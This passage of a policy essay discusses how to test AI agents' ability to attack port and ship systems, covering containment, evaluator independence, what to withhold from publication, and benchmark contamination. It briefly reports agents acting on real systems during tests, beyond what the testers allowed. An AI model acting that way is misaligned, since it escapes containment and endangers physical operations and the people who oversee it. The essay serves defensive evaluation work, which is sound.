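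Terminal software is harder to obtain because the companies that make it have little reason to pay for a test that might embarrass them. A port authority could make cooperation a condition of its next contract. The US Coast Guard's teams could describe how terminals typically set up the software, combining findings from across their missions so that no operator is identifiable. A test system based on that description would be more realistic than a laboratory's guess and less sensitive than a copy of one terminal.

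Working ports and ships are poor places to test autonomous agents, even with the owner's permission. A human tester who sees a crane move unexpectedly will stop, while an agent may take several more actions before anyone intervenes. AISI and OpenAI have both disclosed cases in which agents acted on real systems during tests, and test sites have since tightened containment. A university that tests an AI agent in its laboratory therefore needs to keep the equipment physically separate from the campus network and the internet.

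The evaluators' independence matters as much as their equipment. Several of the tests this field relies on come from companies that sell cybersecurity, including Booz Allen's industrial test and Naval Dome's experiments on ships. A university or government body could run the maritime tests with money from ports, insurers and AI developers, provided the funders agree beforehand to let it publish unfavorable results.

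### What should stay unpublished

Publishing detailed maritime tests lets other researchers check the results and helps operators learn which protections work, but it could also help attackers. Researchers who find a flaw in a browser normally limit that risk by telling its maker and waiting for a fix before they publish. This works badly in shipping, because a crane controller that its maker no longer supports may never get a fix. Published details of its flaws could stay dangerous for decades, rather than a few months as with a browser.

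Publishing the tasks also makes a test less reliable, because models may encounter them in training. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen material about those flaws in training, so it built a private version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. A maritime test would face the same problem and would be harder to replace, because there are fewer suitable systems to build it from.

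Testers could publish the abilities they tested, the exact model version, the number of attempts and successes, the time and cost, the state of the safeguards and the kinds of defence that helped. They should withhold network layouts, the names of vulnerable products, the agents' full logs and anything that amounts to instructions for an attack. The makers and owners of affected equipment should get the details they need to fix it. Irregular handled Astra's discoveries in much this way, describing unknown flaws in general terms and reporting them to those responsible.

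Secrecy makes it easy to hide a weak test, so someone independent should see the whole record. Anthropic's policy for its risk reports offers a template. The company may remove information that others could use to cause harm, but it promises to disclose any removal and try to explain it briefly. When it commissions an outside review, the reviewer judges whether the removals were reasonable. For maritime tests, a coast guard or classification society could do this, since both already handle confidential information about ships.

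### Does shipping need its own tests?

The best argument for sector-specific tests is that a model's skills don't always carry over. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves a model can do at least what was tested, but doesn't show how well the skill will transfer to a different setting. The uneven results on the four industrial controllers are an example. A general test also can't show whether a port's separation between office and crane systems would hold, or whether its staff would notice a false record.

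There is also good evidence against building a maritime test range. Anthropic says it did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and that the model's cyber skill probably reflects general improvement. If general ability drives most of the gains, a maritime range will often confirm what cheaper tests have already shown. It may also become outdated quickly. Agents went from failing AISI's industrial range to completing it within months, and a physical laboratory could take longer than that to build.

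Someone who stole a realistic replica of a port terminal could use it to rehearse an attack or train an agent. Unlike a list of flaws, the replica would stay useful after the makers had fixed those flaws. Ports also differ so much that an agent's failure against one replica would be weak evidence that it would fail against another terminal.

General tests are probably good enough for judging how dangerous a new model is, as long as they include ordinary, weakly defended networks as well as hardened ones. Port offices run much the same email, servers and logins as other offices, and the known terminal closures mostly came from failures in those systems. Sector-specific tests are worth running where no general test can replace them, mainly for the crossing from IT to OT, separate safety systems on marine equipment, and the checks that protect cargo records. These tests measure defences more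 than models, so they wouldn't have to be repeated for every release.

The cheapest first test would use a simulated terminal office with a real terminal operating system (TOS), a basic security product and two or three experienced dispatchers on shift. A university could build it because it needs no cranes or other industrial equipment. The test would measure how long an AI agent's attack takes, when somebody notices and how soon the gate could reopen. An operator could use the results the same year to decide whether to spend money on night-time monitoring, cleaner backups or practice working on paper.
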